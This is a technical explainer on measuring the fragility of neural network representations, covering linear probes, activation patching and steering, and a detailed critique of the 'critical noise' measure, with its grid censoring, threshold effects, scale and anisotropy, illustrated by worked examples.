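# Fragility of neural network representations under perturbation, and what it adds to probing and causal measures

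## Representations, probes, interventions and the senses of fragile

Layer by layer, a neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, before it produces an output. A representation is fragile if a small disturbance destroys what an observer can read from it, the distances between its points, or its effect on the output. Researchers already had two main ways to study representations. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a representation, or they alter the representation and observe what the network does, which is called a causal intervention. It is an open question whether fragility adds anything to these two methods. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, argued that it does, and later corrected one of the paper's main findings. The literature on this claim is new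 and small, and researchers use "fragile" for several different measurements.

### Activations and their geometry

The sentences "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" are one of 240 such pairs in Reblitz-Richardson's dataset. They differ in a single word, and one of them is morally loaded. A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. OLMo-2 1B, the open model at the centre of Reblitz-Richardson's paper, has 16 layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation or hidden state. Reblitz-Richardson averaged these vectors over the tokens to get one per sentence, so at each layer a sentence is a single point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

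Each of the 480 sentences is represented by a point, and the arrangement of these points is their representation geometry. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), a methods paper from neuroscience, characterises this geometry by the matrix of distances among the points. Here there are 114,960 distances, one for each pair of sentences. These distances show, for example, whether the "betrayed" sentence is closer to other morally loaded sentences or to its twin, with which it shares three words out of four.

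### What a probe can and cannot establish

A linear probe computes a score $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$, where $w$ has one weight per coordinate and $b$ is an offset. It classifies the sentence as "moral" if the score is positive and "neutral" if it is negative. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on some of the pairs while the language model stays frozen. Probing accuracy is the share of held-out sentences that the probe classifies correctly. The points where $s(h) = 0$ form a flat decision boundary. An activation's margin is its distance from this boundary, $|s(h)|/\lVert w \rVert$, counted as positive if the classification is correct and negative if it is wrong. Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins. It also uses only the projection of the activations onto $w$, so two quite different geometries can give the same accuracy.

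A high probe score means little without a baseline. On the betrayed/greeted dataset, a classifier that sees only which words occur, with no access to the language model, reaches 86%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the controls that researchers have devised for this sort of problem. One of them, from Hewitt and Liang, gives words random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and subtracts the probe's score on those labels from its score on the real ones.

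A larger problem, which baselines don't address, is that a probe may find information the model never uses, because the two are trained separately. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits $i, j, k$ and has three hidden units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the answer. A probe can still read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit and $k$ from the third.

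Results from trained language models are less clear-cut. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features, to break down the direction of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that ranked high in both the probe and the model's own sensitivity flipped the model's True/False answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team chose the features on half the data and tested on the other half, the rates were 12.2% for features that ranked high in both and 8.5% for probe-only features. The ordering held, but the gap was much narrower, and the result covers only one probe in one model.

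### What an intervention can and cannot establish

Three kinds of intervention recur in this literature. One is ablation, in which researchers replace part of an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and test what the model can no longer do.

Activation patching is more targeted, because it copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In the running example, an experimenter would extend both sentences with "The woman felt" for the model to complete, run the "greeted" version, and save the activations at one layer. They would then run the "betrayed" version, replace its activations at that layer with the saved ones, and see whether the completion moves from something like "hurt" towards something like "welcome". The choice of source and target matters because restoring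 a behaviour by patching shows that the patched part was sufficient for it, while breaking a behaviour shows that the part was necessary. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, breaking one of them changes nothing, and an experimenter who tries only that will conclude that neither matters.

Steering adds a vector instead of replacing one. In the common recipe, which *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes out, the experimenter averages the difference between the two activations over many contrasting pairs and adds the result back at a chosen strength:

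$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

With "betrayed" sentences as $x^+$ and "greeted" ones as $x^-$, a positive $\alpha$ pushes any sentence's activation towards the morally loaded side.

All three reveal an effect on the output but don't show everything the representation holds. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define the behavioural null-space of a network as the set of changes $v$ for which $\psi(x+v) = \psi(x)$ at every activation $x$ under study, where $\psi$ is all the later computation. A test that measures only the output can't detect anything a layer stores purely along these directions, even if a probe could read it easily.

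Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that tokens in an image model that counts objects can encode the count without affecting the answer, and can affect the answer even when probes recover the count poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the tokens covering an object with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same tokens, yet patching one from a two-object image into a one-object image flipped the answer from 1 to 2. The images were synthetic and the patching covered 20 image pairs, so the results show that both mismatches can occur but give little evidence of how often they do.

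In language models, the second gap appears as a difference between what the internal states contain and what the model outputs. *Inside-Out* (2025) scored candidate answers to factual questions using three models' internals and found more knowledge than any output-based score did, with an average relative gap of 40%. The term "hidden knowledge" for this difference is disputed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traced verdicts from the hidden state to the answer and found that information was lost at the last step. Part of the loss arose because 113 of 1,200 free-form responses from an 8-billion-parameter model contained neither of the two possible answers. Whether or not the term is right, testing only the output misses information that the internal state holds.

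Interventions can also fail to do what the experimenter intended. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) judge them by whether the target property changed fully (completeness) and whether everything else stayed the same (selectivity). In the language model BERT, they found a trade-off between the two, and no method was reliable at every layer. Grant and colleagues show that common interventions push activations outside the range that the network produces by itself, where they may activate pathways that are normally inactive. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues demonstrated a case in which this was misleading, but Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are. The same concern applies to fragility tests, because adding random noise to an activation also creates states that the network may never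 produce by itself.

### Four questions to ask of any claim of fragility

"This layer is fragile" is an incomplete statement until it comes with answers to four questions.

*What does the experimenter disturb?* It can be the input, as when someone rewords the sentence, or an activation partway through the network.

Ways to perturb a representation include adding random noise, pushing it in a chosen direction, searching for the worst possible push, and deleting coordinates. The same representation can be fragile under one of these and robust under another. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random step of length $r$ typically moves a point only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ along any given direction, such as the one a probe uses. With 1,024 dimensions, a random step therefore has to be roughly 32 times as long as one aimed straight at the probe's boundary to carry a point across it. Deletion instead tests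 redundancy, meaning whether the property can still be read from the remaining coordinates.

After disturbing the activations, an experimenter can measure a probe's predictions, the pairwise distances between activations, or the model's output. An experimenter who uses a probe must also choose whether to keep the old one or train a new one on the disturbed activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows why this choice matters in networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. Such a network can change its hidden layer and compensate in the next one, keeping the overall function exactly the same. As the hidden layer drifts in this way, a fixed linear decoder soon fails because it no longer matches the hidden layer, even though the network has lost nothing.

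Failure is usually defined by a threshold on accuracy, but averages can hide changes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that the change in a probe's accuracy understated the number of flipped verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because flips from right to wrong cancel flips from wrong to right.

Different answers give four senses of the word.

| Sense | Disturbance | Reading | Failure |
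|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile decoding | Noise in the activation, or deleted coordinates | A probe's verdicts | Accuracy falls below a set level |
| Fragile geometry | Noise in the activation, or deleted coordinates | Pairwise distances | The pattern of distances changes |
| Fragile output | Noise or a directed push in the activation | The model's output | A different answer, or a large shift in its probabilities |
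| Fragility to rewording | New wording with the same meaning | A probe, distances or output | The reading changes although the meaning has not |

Reblitz-Richardson's measure, critical noise, belongs in the first row. It is the lowest level of Gaussian noise at which a trained probe's accuracy drops below a threshold. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) belongs in the second row and compares the distance patterns obtained from different subsets of a representation's coordinates. An activation plateau, the opposite of fragile output, is a region around a real activation in which small changes barely alter what the model does.

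### One representation, several verdicts

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates. The first is +1 for sentences like "She betrayed the woman" and −1 for sentences like "She greeted the woman". The second tracks the topic and takes the values −50, −30, 30 and 50. A probe that reads the sign of the first coordinate has 100% accuracy, but the model's next word depends only on the sign of the second.

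Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to both coordinates lowers the probe's accuracy to about 58%, because its margin of 1 is only a fifth of that standard deviation. The model's next word changes less than once in a billion tries, because even the nearest points are six standard deviations from the boundary where it would change. Most of the geometry also survives, since two points 100 apart typically shift by about 7 relative to each other. Only the distance of 2 between a sentence and its twin is lost in the noise. In this example, decoding is fragile, while the output and the large-scale geometry are robust.

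The reverse is just as easy to construct. Suppose the layer gains a third coordinate that is 0 for every real sentence, and the later layers switch to another word whenever it exceeds 0.1. A push of 0.2 along that coordinate then always changes the output. The distances stay the same, and so do the predictions of a probe that ignores the new coordinate.

A probe can also fail on reworded sentences even when it withstands noise. If the first coordinate were stretched to ±100, noise of this size would no longer cause the probe to make errors. But if that coordinate tracks the word "betrayed" and a few others like it, the model may place "She sold the woman out" at −100, and the probe will get it wrong with no noise at all. Reblitz-Richardson lists transfer to paraphrases as a check and leaves it to future work.

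Khatri measured the effects of one small disturbance in several ways. Changing how many inputs a graphics processor handles at once alters the rounding of its arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, this moved activations in three language models by about 1% of their length. Only 0.076% of probe classifications on the prompt changed, though this figure also includes number formats with less rounding error. An index of overall geometric similarity stayed at 0.995 or higher out of 1, but the overlap in each point's ten nearest neighbours was only about 95%. The model's output changed more often than the probe classifications, with a different first generated token in 2.1% of cases. Once the two runs had produced different text, probe classifications on the later tokens changed 12.9% of the time, against 0.12 to 0.15% where the text still matched. Different text is a stronger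 disturbance than a paraphrase, since its meaning may differ too, but the contrast shows that changing an activation and changing the input can have very different effects on the same probe.

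## Critical noise, the noise level at which a probe fails

Reblitz-Richardson measures how fragile decoding is at each layer by critical noise, $\sigma^*$, the noise level at which a trained probe fails. A lower $\sigma^*$ means more fragile decoding. Two earlier measures, Walking Noise and APEX, also add Gaussian noise to activations, but they track the whole network's output rather than one probe's prediction of one property.

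### The procedure

For OLMo-2 1B and the 240 sentence pairs, an experimenter does the following at each of the 16 layers:

1. Run every sentence through the model and average the layer's activations over the tokens, so that each sentence becomes one vector of 2,048 numbers.
2. Train a linear probe on the vectors from 192 of the pairs, without noise.
3. Check the probe's accuracy on the other 48 pairs (96 sentences), still without noise.
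4. Add an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the 96 test vectors and measure the same probe's accuracy again. Repeat with ten draws of noise and average.
5. Do this for every $\sigma$ on a fixed grid.
6. Record the smallest $\sigma$ at which the average accuracy is below 0.6. If no level on the grid pushes accuracy that low, record the highest level.

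In symbols, if $A(\sigma)$ is the probe's average accuracy under noise of level $\sigma$, $\mathcal{S}$ is the grid and $\tau$ is the threshold,

$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma \in \mathcal{S} : A(\sigma) < \tau\}, \qquad \tau = 0.6.$$

Half of the sentences are morally loaded, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the threshold is ten points above that. The first version of the paper, dated 9 June 2026, used noise levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The revised version adds 30 and 100. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies the same protocol to a second model, with ten draws but only the original five noise levels.

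The experimenter adds the noise to stored copies of the activations, after averaging them over tokens. The network never processes this noise, so the test measures only its effect on the probe's reading, not on the model's output. If the experimenter instead added independent noise to each token of a nine-token sentence before averaging, the averaging would reduce the noise to a third, and every critical noise for such sentences would be three times as high.

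The result also depends on which probe the training produces. This probe has 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 384 sentences, so many different planes separate the training set perfectly, and each gives the test sentences different margins. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, retrained probes on resampled data and compared their directions with the original ones. In the first six layers, the average cosine similarity was 0.74 to 0.80, where 1 would mean the same direction. Those probes were trained on just 32 pairs each, so the main probe's direction is presumably more stable, but it is unclear by how much.

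### A formula for linear probes

If the probe is linear, critical noise can be computed directly from the probe's margins, without simulating the noise. Reblitz-Richardson does this for one experiment in the revised paper. The derivation and worked cases that follow are an independent calculation from the definition, not results from that paper.

Let $m_i$ be the margin of test sentence $i$, which is negative if the probe gets the sentence wrong. Only the part of the noise that points along the probe's weight vector $w$ can carry the sentence across the boundary. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions the layer has. The noisy margin is therefore $m_i + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable, and the probe is right whenever this is positive. That has probability $\Phi(m_i/\sigma)$,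 where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the $n$ test sentences gives

$$A(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the exact critical noise is the $\sigma$ at which this curve falls through 0.6. As $\sigma$ grows, every term approaches one half, so every probe fails eventually.

Suppose that all the margins equal $m$. The curve reaches 0.6 when $\Phi(m/\sigma^*) = 0.6$, which means $m/\sigma^* = 0.253$, so

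$$\sigma^* = \frac{m}{0.253} \approx 3.95\,m.$$

A probe is 100% accurate both on a layer whose margins are all 1 and on a layer whose margins are all 5, but the critical noise is about 3.9 for the first layer and about 19.7 for the second. Critical noise differs because it depends on the size of the margins, while accuracy depends only on their signs.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) related noise to distance before the relation was used on probes. For a single image and a linear classifier, if noise of level $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the boundary lies at distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. With an error rate of 0.4, this is the formula above. The relation is exact for linear classifiers, including linear probes. The paper also tested neural image classifiers, whose boundaries are curved, and found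 that at an error rate of 1% most test images lay close to the linear prediction.

The formula implies that a linear probe's critical noise contains no information beyond its list of 96 margins. The noise sweep is a slow way of summarising that list, and whether the summary is good depends on the grid and the threshold.

### Noise draws, the floor and the cap

The layer whose margins are all 1 has an expected accuracy of 63% at $\sigma = 3$, so the procedure should pass over that level and record 10. But with 96 test sentences, a single draw of noise brings the accuracy below 60% about a quarter of the time, and the experimenter then records 3. Averaging ten draws cuts this risk to about 2%. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson found that single draws made the per-layer values unstable, and that ten draws did not fully fix this on smaller test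 sets. A probe for one category of moral content, with 16 test sentences, had a mean critical noise of 5.50 and a 95% interval from 3.6 to 8.6. That interval covers only the variation between noise draws. Choosing different test sentences or retraining the probe would add more uncertainty. The closed form removes the error from the noise draws but not this additional uncertainty.

The lowest possible $\sigma^*$ is 0.1, the lowest noise level on the grid. A probe whose clean accuracy is already below 0.6 usually counts as failing at that level, even though the noise didn't cause the failure. This happens in OLMo-2 1B before training, when the mean clean accuracy is 58.6% and $\sigma^*$ averages exactly 0.1 in the middle and late layers. On a harder dataset, where the moral meaning depends on combinations of words, Reblitz-Richardson gives the untrained model's critical noise as 0.10 ± 0.00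 over four repeats. The spread is zero because every layer had the minimum value in every repeat, not because the measurement is precise.

A layer with low clean accuracy can still have a critical noise above the floor value, because noise can make a bad probe more accurate. Suppose 55% of the sentences have a margin of 10 and the other 45% are near misses with a margin of −0.1. Clean accuracy is 55%. Noise of level 1 has almost no effect on the first group, but the probe now classifies almost half of the near misses correctly, so accuracy rises to 76%. This layer's critical noise is about 21. These margins are contrived, but the possibility is a reason to report clean accuracy next to every $\sigma^*$.

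The cap at the top of the grid distorted the results more. On the first version's grid, the layers with margins of 1 and 5 both get a critical noise of 10. The first layer's value of 3.9 rounds up to the next level, while the second layer's value of 19.7 is above the highest level. Statisticians call the second case censoring, meaning that the experimenter knows only that the true value is at least as high as the recorded one. With the extended grid, the two layers get 10 and 30.

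The same problem affected real layers. In the first version of the paper, the critical noise of OLMo-2 1B's late layers was at the grid's maximum of 10. On the longer grid it averaged between 30 and 44 for part of training, so the earlier figure mostly reflected the grid's upper limit. In the revised paper, Reblitz-Richardson describes layers that withstand even $\sigma = 100$ as rare.

Some of the companion results still come from the short grid, which stops at 10. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports mean critical noise of 5.02 and 3.81 for two kinds of probe. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the noise to the size of the activations, both had exactly 10.0, and the paper describes the values as converging. But 10 is the top of the grid, so the true values may be equal or far apart. The same paper finds a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 more robust than the 1-billion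 one, with critical noise of about 10.6 against 5.0. The larger model's run used a grid up to 100, while the smaller model's figure seems to come from the short grid, so the cap may account for part of that gap.

The grid is coarse even between the floor and the cap. Neighbouring levels differ by a factor of about three, and the procedure always rounds up. If true values are spread evenly between levels on a logarithmic scale, the recorded ones will be about 1.9 times too high on average. An overestimate of roughly this size appeared when Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the critical noise of three fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B from the margins. The grid had given means of 5.63, 6.94 and 7.38, and the exact values ranged from 2.90 to 4.63.

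Rounding and censoring can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has two layers with true values of 40 and 2, and another has layers at 12 and 8. The first model has the higher mean, 21 against 10. On the short grid, its layers come out as 10 and 3 and the other model's as 10 and 10, so the second model looks more robust. Something similar happened with the fine-tuned copies. Rescaling to activation size on the short grid reversed their order, and the closed form showed that the reversal was an artifact of censoring.

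The longer grid has its own drawback, which is that the highest noise levels dominate the usual summary, a mean over layers. A single layer that moves from 30 to 100 raises a 16-layer mean by 4.4, whereas one that moves from 0.1 to 3, a thirtyfold change, raises it by 0.2.

### What a threshold of 0.6 hides

A third imaginary layer shows the effect of the threshold. Half of its sentences have a margin of 1 and half have a margin of 9, so its mean margin is 5, the same as in the layer where every margin is 5. All three layers have a clean accuracy of 100%.

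| | All margins 1 | All margins 5 | Half 1, half 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at σ = 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy at σ = 1 | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Accuracy at σ = 3 | 63% | 95% | 81% |
| Accuracy at σ = 10 | 54% | 69% | 68% |
| Accuracy at σ = 30 | 51% | 57% | 57% |
| Exact σ* at threshold 0.6 | 3.9 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| Exact σ* at threshold 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The uniform and mixed layers have nearly the same critical noise at Reblitz-Richardson's threshold, but they differ by a factor of more than three at a threshold of 0.9. Half of the mixed layer's sentences are as vulnerable to noise as those in the weakest layer, and the standard measure barely reflects this.

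The tie arises because, when the noise is large compared with the margins, $\Phi(m_i/\sigma)$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4\,m_i/\sigma$, so accuracy depends on little more than the average margin. At a threshold of 0.6, $\sigma^*$ is about four times that average. If all the margins are positive, spreading them out around a fixed average can only lower critical noise, because $\Phi$ flattens as its argument grows. At this threshold, a moderate spread lowers critical noise only slightly.

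At worst, noise reduces the probe's prediction for a correctly classified sentence to a random guess, which is still right half the time. Losing a fraction $f$ of the sentences completely therefore lowers accuracy by only $f/2$. If accuracy starts at 100% and the noise leaves the other sentences untouched, more than 80% of the sentences must be reduced to random guesses before accuracy falls below 0.6. Critical noise at this threshold therefore marks the level at which the probe's predictions have become random for most sentences, long after the first ones did. A threshold of 0.9 is better but still imperfect, since up to 20% of the sentences can be reduced to random guesses without accuracy falling below it.

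Raising the threshold to 0.9 would give nearly all layers the minimum critical noise on the harder dataset, where the probe levels off at about 77% accuracy. The same low threshold can be used for both weak and strong probes.

But comparing weak and strong probes is unfair even with a threshold of 0.6. Suppose 77% of the sentences have a margin of 5 and the other 23% have a margin of −5. Every sentence is as far from the boundary as in the uniform layer, yet critical noise is about 10.4, compared with 19.7 in the uniform layer. It falls by nearly half because the probe makes more mistakes without any noise. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that a probe at 77% has less headroom than one at 96%. This matters for the claim that fragility adds something to accuracy, because a difference in $\sigma^*$ between probes of unequal accuracy may only reflect the difference in accuracy. The informative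 comparisons are between layers or models on which the probes are equally accurate without noise.

Most of these difficulties come from reducing a curve to one number. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) recommends publishing the whole response curve for experiments that vary the severity of a request and record when a model refuses. The same advice applies to the noise test, and following it would take no extra work because Reblitz-Richardson's software toolkit, *DeepSteer*, already plots the results as a grid of layers against noise levels. A reader with that plot can apply any threshold and see which layers are at the floor or the cap.

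### How small is the disturbance?

Fragility is supposed to mean failure under a *small* disturbance. Whether critical noise is small depends on its length relative to the activation's. In a layer with $d$ coordinates, noise of level $\sigma$ typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and an activation whose coordinates have a root-mean-square size of RMS has length $\text{RMS}\cdot\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of the two is typically $\sigma/\text{RMS}$.

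In the revised paper, Reblitz-Richardson also measures critical noise after rescaling each layer to an RMS of 1, which makes $\sigma^*$ equal to the ratio of noise size to activation size. From the point in training where accuracy levels off, the mean over layers stays between about 14 and 15. Taken at face value, this means that the probe falls to 60% accuracy when the noise is about fourteen times as long as the activation. Critical noise is rounded up to the next noise level tested, so the true figure may be closer to seven. Either way, the noise is much larger than the activation, so "fragile" on this measure means fragile relative to other layers.

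A probe can function under such noise because nearly all of a random step misses the one direction that the probe uses. A push aimed straight at the boundary needs only the length of the margin, $m$. Random noise at the critical level has length $\sigma^*\sqrt{d}$, and with $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$ and equal margins that comes to

$$3.95\,m \times 45.3 \approx 179\,m.$$

The random disturbance is 179 times as long as the aimed one but does less damage. It leaves the probe right 60% of the time, while aimed pushes slightly longer than $m$ make the probe wrong on every sentence. A rescaled $\sigma^*$ of 14 corresponds to margins of about 3.5, and the activation is about 45 long, so an aimed push of roughly 8% of the activation's length is enough to make the probe fail, or 4% if the true $\sigma^*$ is nearer seven.

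The $\sqrt{d}$ part of this gap is a well-known result about classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved it for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to curved boundaries with small enough curvature. The remaining factor of four comes from the low threshold. At $\sigma = m$, the noise is 45 times as long as the margin, but the probe is still 84% accurate.

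Fawzi and colleagues also analyzed the case between random noise and a worst-case push, where an adversary can choose the best push but only within a random subspace of $k$ dimensions. The push then has to be about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the margin. For OLMo-2 1B, control over 20 random dimensions out of 2,048, or about 1%, reduces the required length from about 45 margins for pure noise to about 10.

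Critical noise also depends on how the noise is spread across directions. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, define robustness as the smallest noise scale that changes a classifier's label with a chosen probability, which is critical noise for a single input. For Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$ and a fixed total variance, they show that this scale is proportional, up to constants, to the margin times $\lVert w\rVert / \lVert\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\rVert$. For a given margin, the scale therefore depends on how much of the noise lies along $w$, the probe's direction. Noise confined to directions that the probe ignores would never change its label, and noise concentrated along $w$ would be nearly as efficient as a perturbation chosen to change it. Reblitz-Richardson uses noise that is equally strong in every direction, which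 is a reasonable default, but the disturbances that a layer meets in practice, such as rounding errors or further training, need not be.

If all sentences in a layer had the same margin $m$, both tests would rank layers the same way, because the aimed push and the critical noise would both be proportional to $m$. With unequal margins, the rankings can differ. Under aimed pushes of length $r$, a probe's accuracy is the share of sentences whose margin exceeds $r$. Pushes of length 2 leave the uniform layer at 100% and cut the mixed layer to 50%, although their critical noise differs by only 2%.

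## What critical noise mixes together

A high critical noise does not show how a layer stores a property. Reblitz-Richardson attributes critical noise to two factors, margin and redundancy. A feature is redundant if it is encoded in many directions, so it can survive noise that destroys any one of them. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that critical noise does not separate the two factors, and that a low value can also come from the scale of the activations, their uneven spread across directions, or unstable probe training. For a linear probe, $\sigma^*$ depends only on the margins, so all of these factors act through them. Invented layers make it possible to change one factor at a time.

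### Redundancy

Suppose a layer has 16 coordinates, each +1 for a morally loaded sentence and −1 for a neutral one. The best linear probe weights them equally. With weights of 1/4, which give $w$ a length of 1, every sentence has a margin of 16 × 1/4 = 4. In a second layer, one coordinate is ±4 and the other 15 are always zero. The best probe uses only that coordinate, and every margin is again 4. Since $\sigma^*$ is about 3.95 times the margin, both layers have a critical noise of about 15.8.

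Deleting coordinates distinguishes the two layers. Setting one coordinate of the first layer to zero leaves the same probe with 15 of its 16 contributions and a margin of 3.75. Deleting the important coordinate of the second layer removes the property entirely. Deleting eight coordinates at random lowers the first layer's margin to 2, but in the second layer it destroys the property half the time.

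The noise test gives both layers the same result because a rotation of the space turns one into the other, and Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions is unaffected by rotation. Deletion singles out the coordinate axes, so it is affected. (Deleting a *direction* would not help here, because in each layer the two classes differ along only one.)

Redundancy raises critical noise. One coordinate at ±1 has a margin of 1, while 16 copies of it have a margin of 4, because the noise in the copies partly averages out. But a single large coordinate can raise the margin just as much, so a high $\sigma^*$ is not evidence that a property is stored in many places. Reblitz-Richardson's protocol has no deletion step, which could distinguish the two cases.

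Deletion tests on image models have found a lot of redundancy. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), many random subsets of a layer's neurons did about as well as the whole layer on new tasks. How large a subset had to be depended on the task and on how the network had been trained. In a network trained to resist adversarial examples, a random 10% of the neurons scored above 90% on an index of similarity to the full layer.

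Deleting one coordinate at a time is not enough to establish redundancy, though. Suppose each of 16 coordinates independently has the right sign for only 75% of sentences. A majority vote, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right 98% of the time, and deleting one coordinate leaves it at 98%. But no coordinate holds the property by itself, whereas each of the 16 copies did. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes this ambiguity in a real network and resolves it by rebuilding a block from a small number of directions. The rebuilding works if the block repeats a few computations many times, and fails if the block uses a distributed code. By this test, redundancy fell from 183-fold to 14-fold with depth.

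### Scale

If we multiply every activation in a layer by 8, a probe with the same weights and an offset eight times as large classifies every sentence as before, but its margins and $\sigma^*$ are also eight times as large. In the layer with 16 copies, $\sigma^*$ rises from 15.8 to 126, although the layer encodes nothing new.

Whether the change would affect the network depends on the network's design. In Llama and Qwen models, each block first rescales its input to a standard size, so the next block would receive the same input as before. OLMo-2's blocks normalize their outputs instead, so the next block would receive an input eight times as large.

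The length of an activation vector seems to carry little information about the properties researchers usually probe for. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 were almost as accurate as probes trained on the raw ones, while probes given only the length were close to chance. This was true even for Gemma models, where the length varies much more than in Llama or Qwen.

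In the first version of the fragility paper, Reblitz-Richardson defended using raw noise levels by arguing that each measurement uses one probe and one set of activations, which fixes the scale. This argument works for a single measurement, but the paper mainly compared layers and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), and scale differs across both. The revised version attributes much of the original pattern to scale.

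The revised paper uses RMS normalization, which rescales each layer to an RMS of 1 and so divides $\sigma^*$ by the layer's original RMS. The layers at ±1 and ±8 have original RMS values of 1 and 8, so normalization gives both a $\sigma^*$ of 15.8, completely removing the effect of scale.

### Shape

RMS averages over all coordinates, so it describes a layer poorly if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Activations are called anisotropic if they spread much further in some directions than in others. The participation ratio measures how even the spread is:

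$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). The ratio runs from 1, if all the variance is in one direction, up to the number of directions, if they share it equally. With four directions:

- variances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4² / 4 = 4;
- variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 100² / 9,412 ≈ 1.06.

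Language models often resemble the second case. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of values are enormous, which they loosely define as above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's output for a short text met this definition. The largest was around 2,000, and the median was 0.2. These values always occurred in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, and they hardly varied with the input. Setting the four to zero ruined the model's performance, but replacing them with their averages did no harm, so they work like constants.

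The fragility protocol averages over tokens, which can turn such a constant into a variable. A value of 2,000 on the first token adds 222 to the average for a nine-token sentence and 200 for a ten-token sentence. The averaged coordinate therefore varies with sentence length, and this variation is far larger than any variation in an ordinary coordinate.

In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, from September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson measured how concentrated the variance is in three models.

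| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | PR, raw | PR, each coordinate standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

Llama's participation ratio is only 1.5, even though its largest coordinate holds just a third of the variance. This is probably because several large coordinates rise and fall together, and the participation ratio counts such a group as one direction. The concentration also depends on the token. Llama's outlier appears on the tokens of the request but not on the control token just before the model's answer.

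Estimates of the participation ratio (PR) are also biased. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) approximates the reciprocal of the usual estimate as $1/\mathrm{PR} + 1/P + 1/Q$, for $P$ inputs and $Q$ coordinates that all respond about equally strongly. With 2,048 coordinates and a true value of 100, the estimate would be about 80 from 480 sentences and about 48 from 96. Noise in the activations raises the estimate, according to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), because it adds a little variance in every direction.

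Shape matters for critical noise because one outlier coordinate can distort the normalized value. If the layer with 16 copies gains a seventeenth coordinate that is ±100 for reasons unrelated to morality, the best probe gives it no weight, so the margins and the raw $\sigma^*$ of 15.8 stay the same. But the layer's RMS rises from 1 to 24, so the normalized $\sigma^*$ falls to 0.65 and the encoding looks 24 times as fragile, even though it hasn't changed.

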